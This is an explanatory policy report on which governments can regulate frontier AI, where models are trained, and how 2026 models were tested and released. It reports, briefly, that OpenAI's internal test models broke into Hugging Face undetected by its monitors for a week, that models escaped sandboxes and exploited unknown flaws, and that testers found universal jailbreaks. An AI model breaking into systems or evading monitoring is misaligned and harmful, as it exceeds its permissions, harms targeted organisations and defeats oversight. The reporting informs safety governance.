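# Where frontier AI is built, tested and first released, and which governments can act on it

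## What gives a government power over an AI model?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest capability of its time. Few companies can afford to train one. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) counted five to ten such companies in the United States and put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Governments worry about these companies, known as frontier developers, because their models might help someone mount a large cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or might act in ways the developer neither intended nor noticed. Legislators in several countries have responded by writing safety rules, or have started to.

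A rule needs someone who can apply it, which is difficult when the work behind an AI model is spread across countries. A developer can have its offices in one country, rent computers in a second, depend on chips from a third and have customers everywhere. Each of those countries' governments has some power over the model at some stage, but the amount varies considerably. It depends partly on how companies build models and partly on what international law lets a state do beyond its own border.

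### From training to release

An AI developer produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. In pretraining, the first stage, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a body of text that includes nearly the whole internet. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further, using worked examples and rewards for good answers, so that the model follows instructions, refuses some requests and works through hard problems at length.

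Both stages take compute, the processing capacity needed to train or run a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The older view was that pretraining used about 99 per cent of a model's training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 per cent and expected its share to grow. Newer models also do better on many tasks when given more compute during use. A finished model therefore still depends on data centres, so a government that can act on them keeps some influence after training ends.

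The developer tests the model, often during post-training, and sometimes brings in an outside contractor or a government institute. Around the same time, its staff may move from experimenting with the model to using it for real work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They may also give the model permissions that no customer would get, such as access to the company's private code or the ability to launch new training runs.

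First release is when people other than the developer and its testers can first use the model. Often these are a few selected partners, and public release comes later. Some models may never be released to the public. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to keep a growing number of their most advanced systems for internal use, possibly for as long as those systems run.

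A company can release a model as a hosted service or as open weights. With a hosted model, users send requests over the internet while the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, so the developer can change or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone may download and run the weights, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

### Making rules and enforcing them

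International lawyers distinguish three kinds of jurisdiction. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) takes its definitions from the *Restatement (Fourth)*, a 2018 statement of US foreign relations law by the American Law Institute. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its authority to apply law to them, in particular through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority "to exercise its power to compel compliance with law".

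States have wide freedom to prescribe. They need what the *Restatement* calls a "genuine connection" with the thing they regulate, and three connections do most of the work for AI:

- Territory covers people, property and conduct inside the state, so it covers a data centre on its soil whoever owns the machines.
- Nationality covers a state's citizens and companies wherever they act. A government can regulate a locally incorporated developer even when the developer trains its models abroad.
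- Effects cover conduct elsewhere that has, in the wording that the online casebook H2O reprints, "a substantial effect within its territory".

States also claim jurisdiction over threats to their security, some crimes against their nationals, and a few crimes of universal concern, but these grounds matter less for an ordinary safety rule.

The effects ground, on which a state claims power over foreign conduct because of its effects at home, causes the most friction. In 1993 the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to British reinsurance companies whose conduct had harmed American insurers, although Britain already had its own competition rules for them. This ground is also hard to use early, since a model in training has usually had no effect on anybody abroad. The older *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* included conduct that "is intended to have"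 a substantial effect, but that is little help when the developer intends no harm. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, suggested that the bill the British government was then preparing should cover any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country. That would let Britain claim power over the company before any harm occurred, though it would still need a way to enforce the law against it.

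States with large markets have the easier option of making compliance a condition of selling on their territory. The EU did this when it required foreign technology companies to follow its data protection rules, and it has since done the same with its AI Act. Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law* describes this as using a territorial "hook" to regulate a business that operates across borders. Much of the resulting change in behaviour happens outside the state's territory, even though the legal claim is based on activity within it.

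*Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* (Dodge, Roberts and Stephan, 2018) argues that international law restrains courts even less because, immunities aside, custom sets no general limit on which defendants a court may hear cases against. Dodge, Roberts and Stephan drafted the jurisdiction chapters of the *Restatement (Fourth)*. States that think a foreign court has claimed too much jurisdiction decline to recognise its judgments. Ryngaert thinks the genuine-connection requirement may also apply to courts. Either way, a court that fines a foreign developer can collect only from assets its own state can seize, unless another state's courts agree to help.

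Enforcement is much more tightly confined. The standard authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that no state may use its power inside another's territory unless a treaty or custom allows it. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish collier on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the authorities arrested the French officer who had been on watch, and a court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France objected that only French courts could try him, but the Permanent Court found that Turkey had broken no rule of international law by prosecuting him. Turkey could punish the officer because he had come ashore. If the ship had returned to France instead, Turkish police could not lawfully have gone there to arrest him.

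Under the principle of sovereignty, each state is the supreme public authority on its own land, so foreign officials may not make arrests, seize evidence or inspect buildings there without its consent. States sometimes give that consent. After flight MH17 was shot down in 2014, Ukraine agreed that the Netherlands could prosecute over the killing of people who were not Dutch. States have also broken the rule. Israeli agents abducted Adolf Eichmann from Argentina, and the UN Security Council condemned the abduction.

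Digital evidence has made the line somewhat less clear. A government can order a company within its reach to hand over data stored on servers abroad, without sending officials across a border. Ryngaert considers the legality of such orders unsettled. They are relevant to AI because weights, training records and test results are all data.

### When a legal claim becomes a practical lever

A government has a practical lever over an AI model if it can inspect, delay, change or stop the model, or punish those responsible for it. A statute alone is not enough. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) points out that several governments may claim the same data centre, and that whether any claim becomes control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. For a safety rule, it is useful to break control down into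 four conditions.

A government needs legal authority under its own law, since officials who lack it will lose in court. It needs something it can act on, which may be people, assets, servers, goods at the border or access to its market. It also needs to know what AI companies are doing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill of 2025, would let regulators request code, data and weights. But Kwon and Casper observe that regulators must already know which companies to investigate, and nothing outside a company reveals a model that is used only internally. Companies could disclose this information voluntarily, but the government would then know only what they chose to share.

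The last condition, which isn't written into any statute, is that the government is willing to act. Ryngaert notes that in competition law, exporting countries may tolerate a cartel as long as it raises national welfare, while importing countries pay the higher prices and want to stop it. A country that is proud of its AI company, or collects taxes from it, may be similarly tempted to tolerate harm the company causes abroad.

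A government can hold any of four positions in relation to a model, and each lets it act on different things. The home state has the developer's headquarters, staff and main assets. The host state has the data centre. A supplier state is a source of the chips, the memory or the machines that make them. A market state has the users. One government can hold several positions at once.

### One model and five countries

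Suppose a company in country A designs a model. It rents servers in B from a local cloud company, and the servers hold chips from C. A contractor in D tests the model over the internet, and the company sells access to it in E. Dates in this invented example are given in months after the chips are ordered.

C can act first, by refusing to let the chips leave in month 0. Without substitutes, the project must then shrink or wait. This step is powerful but crude, because nobody in C can yet know what the model will be like, and the same chips could be used for weather forecasting. Once the chips are in B, C can no longer seize them, but it can threaten to withhold the next shipment.

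B gains power over the model when the servers arrive, some months before training starts in month 6. Its inspectors can enter the building, and its courts can order the cloud company to cut off the customer. Cutting off the customer would halt training at once but might not end the project, since the developer may have saved a recent copy of the weights in another country and can resume there if it finds enough chips. B may also struggle to learn what is being trained, because the cloud company can see that a customer has used thousands of chips for months but may not know what for.

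A can act at every stage, from the first design to the last sale. Its officials cannot enter the data centre in B, but they can order the company's directors to stop the training run, and engineers in A can then shut it down over the network. They can also question staff, demand documents and forbid internal use, which begins in month 11. At that stage, A is almost the only government with power over the people involved. If the cloud company were also from A, A would have a second way to act on the data centre, through its operator. This is common, since American companies run many of the data centres outside the United States.

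D becomes involved at month 12, when the contractor starts its tests. It could require the contractor to report dangerous findings, or forbid the tests. Neither step would stop the model, and a developer that dislikes the terms can hire testers in another country. But D can get information some months before the public has any, and could pass it to A or E.

E has to wait until month 15, when the company first releases the model to selected partners. It can then fine the company's local branch, demand changes or bar the sale. If E bars the sale, the company loses its revenue there but keeps the model. The company may leave E if the market is small, but if it is large, the threat of exclusion may persuade the company to change its practices well before month 15, including how it trains and tests.

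If the company instead publishes the weights in month 17, E can still punish businesses in its territory that misuse the model, and A can still punish the developer. But neither can have the model withdrawn, because many others will have copies that the developer doesn't control. Caputo and colleagues add that harm from open models is harder to trace to the company that first provided them, which weakens rules that place duties on that company.

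### Why timing matters

In the invented case, staff in A had used the model for four months before E could act on it. A fault in the model or a theft of its weights could do damage in that time, before any sale, so the delay matters more than it would if the main danger came from customers. An internal model may already have wide permissions and few safeguards, and it may be helping to build its successor. Kwon and Casper cite a remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, that its Claude model plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude".

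Kwon and Casper trace the problem to ordinary product regulation, which assumes that development ends before use begins and that the risk comes from outside users. On those assumptions, duties can start when the product enters the market. Other dangerous industries are regulated differently. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial plans to the regulator before they test on people.

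Researchers disagree about how far existing AI laws share this fault. Stix and colleagues read more than 20 passed and proposed texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Kwon and Casper accept that some laws reach internal use, but argue that regulators still cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what those systems can do. Such laws therefore meet the condition of authority set out above, but not the condition of knowledge.

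One possible solution is to attach duties to the company instead of the product. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating a developer once, for example, its yearly spending on AI research or compute passes a set amount. The duties would apply while a model is still in training and would cover matters such as how the company guards against sabotage by its own staff. This suits the company's home state, which has the power to enforce them. A state that has only customers can write the same rule, but a developer that has not yet begun to sell there has little reason to comply.

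## Where are frontier models trained, and why there?

Most frontier training in late 2026 takes place in the United States, and most of the rest in China. The size of the US lead depends on whether one counts by developers' headquarters, server location or chip ownership. Developers often keep their data-centre arrangements secret, so researchers estimate where training takes place from model databases, trade statistics, company accounts and satellite images.

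### Headquarters, servers and chips

*Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, by Poleg, finds that developers headquartered in the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated compute behind notable AI models. Poleg uses the research institute Epoch AI's database, with data to August 2026, and splits a model's compute equally when its developers are in several countries. He has to leave out models without a compute estimate, which is a real gap because Epoch has had only limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025, according to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Counting by headquarters also doesn't show where the machines are, so a model that a San Francisco company trained in Norway would count as American.

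Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* provides the best recent estimate of where the servers are, based on customs records and figures for domestic chip production. It estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Customs records depend on what traders declare, so they can be wrong. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports, and Epoch thinks smuggling could explain the difference. The records also don't show whether a chip will be used to train a frontier model, answer users' questions or recommend videos.

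A slower method is to look for the buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers search satellite pictures for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. They count and measure the fans on the cooling units to work out how much heat the units can remove, then use that to infer the site's IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware. They then estimate the number of chips from the kinds the owner has been buying. The power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, so a site listed at 1,000 megawatts probably has between 700 and 1,400. In December 2026 the researchers thought they had covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the sites they have found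 are American, partly because they have looked hardest there, so the database is better for studying particular sites than for working out national shares.

The United States has a similar lead in chip ownership, and China has a smaller share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides estimated sales of the leading chips among buyers, using company accounts and analysts' estimates. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute. Google had about a quarter, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent. This count omits smuggled chips and any foreign servers that Chinese companies rent. Chips can also be outside their owner's home country. Oracle, for example, has a site in Batam, Indonesia. And the owners are often not the users, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent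 almost all of their compute.

Older figures of 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), are still cited. Epoch AI has since retired the underlying dataset, which covered an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity in March 2025. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who also used Epoch's cluster data, treated the Chinese numbers as a lower bound. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a newer publication from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the old Epoch figures for its claim that 90 per cent of frontier computing power is in the United States and China. The change from 15 to 10 per cent is not evidence of a Chinese decline, because the two methods differ so much.

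### How much compute does China have?

China has 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power on one recent count and 10 per cent on another, and smuggling may explain much of the difference. Researchers compare chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their peak speed. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and the lower count gives China just over 5 per cent of them, or a little more than 1 million. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought another 660,000 into China by then (90 per cent interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). Adding the central estimate raises China's share to between 8 and 9 per cent, close to the 10 per cent customs figure.

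Other estimates are higher because they include chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives estimates by two writers, one based on the chips China could have obtained and the other on what its models would need. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though the writers were confident only in the order of magnitude. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, put the figure at 4.6 million in October 2026, including about 1 million through foreign cloud services, according to a second-hand account in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The world's stock of chips roughly tripled in 2025, so a larger number for late 2026 doesn't necessarily mean that China has a larger share.

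### Developers and their sites

The table lists ten developers and the sites researchers have linked to them. The owners and users come mainly from a list Epoch AI compiled in June 2026, and the power figures are Epoch AI's estimates for November. A company listed as a site's user does some of its work there, which may or may not include training.

| Developer | Headquarters | Known operating sites | Undisclosed or not established |
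|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Abilene, Texas (Oracle, 824 MW); Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft, 636 MW); Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | How it and Microsoft divide the Fairwater sites |
| Anthropic | United States | New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, 1,037 MW); Madison County, Mississippi (Amazon); Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee (xAI) | Which Google sites it rents |
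| Google DeepMind | Britain, with an American parent | Many Google sites, including Pryor, Oklahoma; New Albany, Ohio; Omaha, Nebraska | How Google divides them between DeepMind, cloud customers and other work |
| Meta | United States | Prometheus, Ohio, and several others | How much goes to frontier models and how much to ranking posts and advertisements |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | United States | Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee (946 MW) | How much of the site it keeps for itself |
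| Mistral | France | None in Epoch's list | Training sites not established |
| DeepSeek | China | None in Epoch's list | Training sites not established |
| Alibaba | China | Zhangbei, Hebei (about 130,000 H100-equivalents) | Which models it trains there |
| Moonshot AI | China | None in Epoch's list | Training sites not established; disputed claim about Thailand |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | None in Epoch's list | Training sites not established |

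Absence from Epoch's list is weak evidence of secrecy. Epoch's researchers look mainly for large sites and have found less than half of the world's AI compute, so they can easily miss a smaller developer. Most public information about the Chinese companies concerns their chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that DeepSeek's own infrastructure runs on Huawei chips, but does not name a site. Critics have accused Moonshot of training partly on restricted American chips in countries such as Thailand. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

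Google DeepMind has its main office in London, but every operating site that Epoch links to it is in the United States. The same is true of the sites listed for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Together, these five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to weaker models, open-weight models run by other companies, and work such as ranking posts. The United States therefore probably has a larger share of frontier training than its 72 per cent share of all AI compute, though this is an inference from a partial list of sites.

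The two largest sites also show why power is an imperfect guide to training capacity. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has more power, at 1,037 MW, which exceeds the average draw of the city of San Diego. xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 MW but more compute, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents against New Carlisle's 818,000. Amazon uses its own Trainium chips and xAI mainly uses Nvidia's, so Colossus 2 gets about 50% more compute per megawatt.

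Even so, New Carlisle is enormous by the standards of other countries. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), found that this one site appeared to have more computing power than all the major AI data centres that companies have publicly reported in Europe combined. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation.

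### What decides the location

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think speed matters more in deciding where data centres go than cheap electricity and tax breaks, the usual explanation. They built a financial model of a 100 MW data centre over its twelve-year life in ten countries, excluding China. They estimate that it would be worth about $10 billion to an American owner over those twelve years and bring in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. A one-year delay would cost the owner about $550 million, compared with $441 million if the price of electricity doubled and $338 million if the owner lost the typical state tax incentives. By these estimates, a company should accept twice the American price for power if it can start a year sooner.

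The time from project approval to running chips varies greatly by country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany, where the grid is badly congested. Much of the variation comes from permits and queues to connect to the grid. The American figure reflects places like Texas more than California, and local limits on data centres could lengthen the wait. A developer can avoid part of the queue by generating its own power. The Abilene site has gas turbines beside the buildings, and OpenAI had the site's first phase running in 13 months.

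These estimates leave out the early work of finding land and getting permission to use it, which companies rarely disclose. The modelled site is also about a tenth the size of New Carlisle. A gigawatt is harder to find in one place than 100 MW, so the wait for power probably matters even more at frontier scale, but the model doesn't test this.

Few companies can afford to build at that size anywhere. Epoch's rule of thumb is that a site costs $38 billion per gigawatt, including $26 billion for servers and networking. At that rate, a site like New Carlisle costs about $39 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026. Heffernan reports that Goldman Sachs projected $764 billion for the five biggest American spenders and about $102 billion for the main Chinese ones. Servers make up most of the cost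 and are priced much the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour give a country little advantage.

Not everyone agrees that power is what holds companies back. CNAS (2026) argued in May that the production of AI chips had become a binding constraint, because new factories take years to build. Both claims can be true if chip production limits how much the world can build in total, while power decides which country the chips go to, since an owner with a fixed delivery of chips will send them wherever it can power them first. That fits the United States and its allies fairly well.

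China has power available, but good chips are scarce. At Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, Huawei has four buildings with a capacity of 286 MW, three of them in operation. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports Epoch's estimate that they hold about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Horinger has about 30 per cent of Colossus 2's power capacity but only 7 per cent of its compute. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's software tools are also less stable and less well documented than Nvidia's. For that reason, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them. Where a Chinese developer trains may therefore depend on where it can get access to such chips, including through servers it rents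 in Southeast Asia.

The availability of staff affects the choice of site less directly. A large project needs grid engineers, construction managers and electricians on site, and a country without enough of them will build slowly. The researchers who design the model can work elsewhere, as they do at Google DeepMind. That helps explain why headquarters cluster in a few cities while the biggest data centres are in places like New Carlisle.

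Training needs fast links between machines, which favours single, very large sites. During training, thousands of chips each process a different portion of the data, then combine their results to update the weights before any of them can continue. They repeat this many times, so one slow connection can delay all the chips. Developers can spread a run over several sites if the connections are good enough, but using one campus is simpler. Epoch's retired dataset included some clusters without the networking needed for demanding AI work, so counting chips overstates how many could take part in one frontier run.

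The last consideration is security. A training site holds the model's complete weights, which thieves may try to copy, so a developer has reason to prefer a country whose government it trusts and a cloud company that can keep intruders out. It is hard to say how much this affects the choice of site, because developers don't publish their reasoning and the Carnegie model doesn't include security.

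### Why serving users is more spread out

Most of these pressures weaken once the model is finished. Different users' requests can run on separate groups of chips, possibly on different continents, because the groups don't need to exchange results. A cloud company can therefore put copies of the weights in many ordinary data centres. It may do this to shorten the delay for users or to satisfy customers who want their data to stay in the country.

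Other companies often serve a developer's models as well. Microsoft and Amazon run OpenAI's models for their own cloud customers on machines that OpenAI doesn't control. Epoch AI estimates that counting the compute Microsoft uses for this would add roughly a quarter to what OpenAI itself used at the end of 2025. Open-weight models spread even faster. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Alibaba and Tencent offered it on their clouds within hours.

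Smaller models can be trained in many more countries. South Korea's SK Telecom trained a national model, A.X K1, with between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips over about 73 days, according to CNAS. By comparison, the Abilene site had an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips in December 2025. Most governments that want their own model spend less than South Korea did and adapt an existing open-weight model to their language.

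### Sites abroad, operating and planned

DayOne Nusajaya, in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, is the largest operating site that Epoch has found outside the United States. At 473 MW, it ranked fifth in the world in November 2026. Epoch's June list gives no user for it. Oracle's site in Batam had about 84,000 H100-equivalents in May. The cloud company Nscale runs a site for Microsoft in Sines, Portugal, which had about 32,000 H100-equivalents in April. Epoch expects that site to reach 470,000 in late 2027.

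In the Gulf, planned compute far exceeds what is running. OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 are building Stargate UAE, where Epoch counted no operating compute in June 2026. Epoch expected the site to have 250,000 H100-equivalents in December and 2 million by the start of 2028, the latter nearly twice what Colossus 2 had in November 2026. A cluster that Oracle already operates for the government of Abu Dhabi has just over 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

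War could hold back the Emirati plans. The Iranian military has publicly threatened AI infrastructure in the region, including Stargate UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a short conflict, with a six-month delay and somewhat higher costs, would leave returns in the UAE 1.7 per cent below those in the United States. A longer one would leave them 7.8 per cent below and drop the country from first place to sixth. These scenarios may be too mild, because they assume that war insurance costs 0.5 or 1 per cent of capital spending a year, while the same paper cites an estimate of $5 million for $100 million of cover. An owner who insured most of a site at that price would pay several times more than the scenarios assume.

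Europe's plans are at an earlier stage. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its "AI Gigafactories" programme, which is meant to support very large computing sites. A year later, nobody had begun to build one. France and Australia have plans for sites of about a gigawatt, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect these sites at best to match what the leading companies built years earlier. In China, Huawei is aiming for about 151,000 H100-equivalents at a second campus, in Wuhu, by December 2027.

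These announcements warrant some caution. Epoch includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a good chance of completion, and even those plans can slip. Microsoft paused work on the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025. Governments' published investment totals are less strict about what they count, and CNAS warns that its own figures mix announced intentions with money already spent. By CNAS's figures, the UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed public investment in national AI projects.

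The new sites seem unlikely to end American dominance by 2028. The five largest sites by planned power in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) are all in the United States, led by Fairwater Wisconsin (2,263 MW) and New Carlisle (1,925 MW). Many of the projects elsewhere also depend on American companies. CNAS tracks more than 170 government-backed national projects to build AI infrastructure or models. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. A country can therefore host a data centre and still rely on American firms to supply its chips or run it.

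## Where are models tested and first released?

In 2026, the strongest American models were released in stages, and Americans got most of the early access. The main exception was Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which for a few weeks in the autumn looked likely to lose its early access.

### The developer's own tests

The developer has the fullest access of any tester, since it holds the weights and can run the model without safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tested whether GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy before releasing the model in September. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

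Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws discovered more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a well-defended web browser, and it broke out of the sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical.

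A developer can also do more about a bad result than anyone else. It can retrain the model, add safeguards, delay the release or cancel it. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and trained the model to refuse more requests. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran these tests and decided that the remaining risk was acceptable.

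Outsiders often cannot repeat a developer's tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, found that some of Anthropic's headline results depended on in-house methods, large computing budgets or model settings that ordinary customers can't get. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with simulated attacks, but no US federal law does.

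### Internal use before release

Staff may use a model for months before the public can. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. At launch, the company said its staff were already using the model for programming, sales and customer support. Companies rarely publish when staff began using a model, so it is hard to tell whether a gap of about seven months is typical.

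Usually, the only people watching during this period work for the company. OpenAI has automated monitors that check the reasoning and actions of its internal models and can stop unauthorised activity. But such monitoring can fail. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't know for a week. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that one was an unreleased model that OpenAI has never publicly named and has since deactivated. Government tests shortly before release might never have covered that model, because it was never released.

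### Private contractors

Some developers also invite private testers. According to Quartz, Anthropic said before launching Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 that the US government, AISI and third-party organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the models. None had found a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules.

A contractor normally tests a model over the internet. The developer decides how long the tests last, whether to switch off the safeguards and whether to show the model's reasoning. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the London defence think tank RUSI, points out that there is no agreement on how much access is enough. The EU's code of practice for AI developers asks for "appropriate access" without defining it.

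A contractor that finds something alarming can tell the developer, and can tell the public if its contract allows. When METR, an American non-profit, reported on GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. Contractors cannot stop a release, and a developer may not rehire one that presses too hard.

### The American and British government testers

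The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* says that the newer agreements cover tests both before and after release, and that developers may supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Testers need these versions to learn what someone who stole the weights could do with them, because a refusal shows only that the safeguards worked that time.

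An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process that should give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. No law requires developers to take part. The White House planned to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The order also classifies the method for measuring cyber capabilities, so outsiders can't tell which models qualify or what would count as a bad result.

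CAISI can warn the developer and the rest of the government about a dangerous model, but its agreements give it no veto. Other parts of the government have stronger tools. On 12 June, a Commerce Department export-control order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

CAISI is also short of money and leadership. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story from November. By then it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent head, and it had stopped publishing its safety reports. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the centre to alter or mute its findings, while others think being closer to the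 president could bring it more money.

AISI, which the British government set up in 2023, also has access to models before release under voluntary agreements. It can test them without their usual safeguards, as it did in Zero Energy, a simulated attack on the network of a fictional research company. AISI took five months to design, build and secure the exercise. *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, in The Straits Times, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of OpenAI's model, solved it in just over five hours. AISI considers the result a conservative estimate of the model's abilities, although the simulated company had no human defenders, which real targets often have.

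When AISI finds a weakness, it works with the developer to fix it. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gives one measure of progress: the time AISI staff needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. AISI could still get round the safeguards of every system it tested. It can publish what it finds, but it can't delay a release. It published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI opened GPT-6.2 Astra to paying users.

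### Who received the 2026 models first

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the AI Security Institute (AISI). The model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Anthropic did not release it to the public. It gave access to more than forty organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, through Project Glasswing. Techzine reports that they could use the model only for defence. The first users were mainly American, including government agencies and several banks, but AISI could also test it, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

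In June, Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 was the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners, beginning with those in Glasswing. The company did the same in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

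OpenAI divided access to Astra in a similar way. It gave the full cyber features to a small group that included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so it is unclear how many were foreign.

| Model and release date (2026) | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Most of the first partners, including government agencies | AISI could test it | No EU agency among the first partners |
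| Fable 5, 9 June | Government tests, then general release | AISI tests, then general release | General release |
| Mythos 5, 9 June | Government tests, then selected partners | AISI tests before launch | Cybersecurity agency's access confirmed on 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Vetted organisations | No access for AISI before launch | Cybersecurity agency still without it on 10 September |
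| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Government among the first users of the full cyber features | AISI tests before release | Cybersecurity agency had access within about a week |

### How the EU got Mythos 5

European governments began asking for access to Mythos in the spring, after learning that it was finding flaws in systems that European banks and public bodies used every day. No European institution could see the findings. The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the European Commission, the EU's executive, to ask that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, get access to the model. A parliamentary committee also invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

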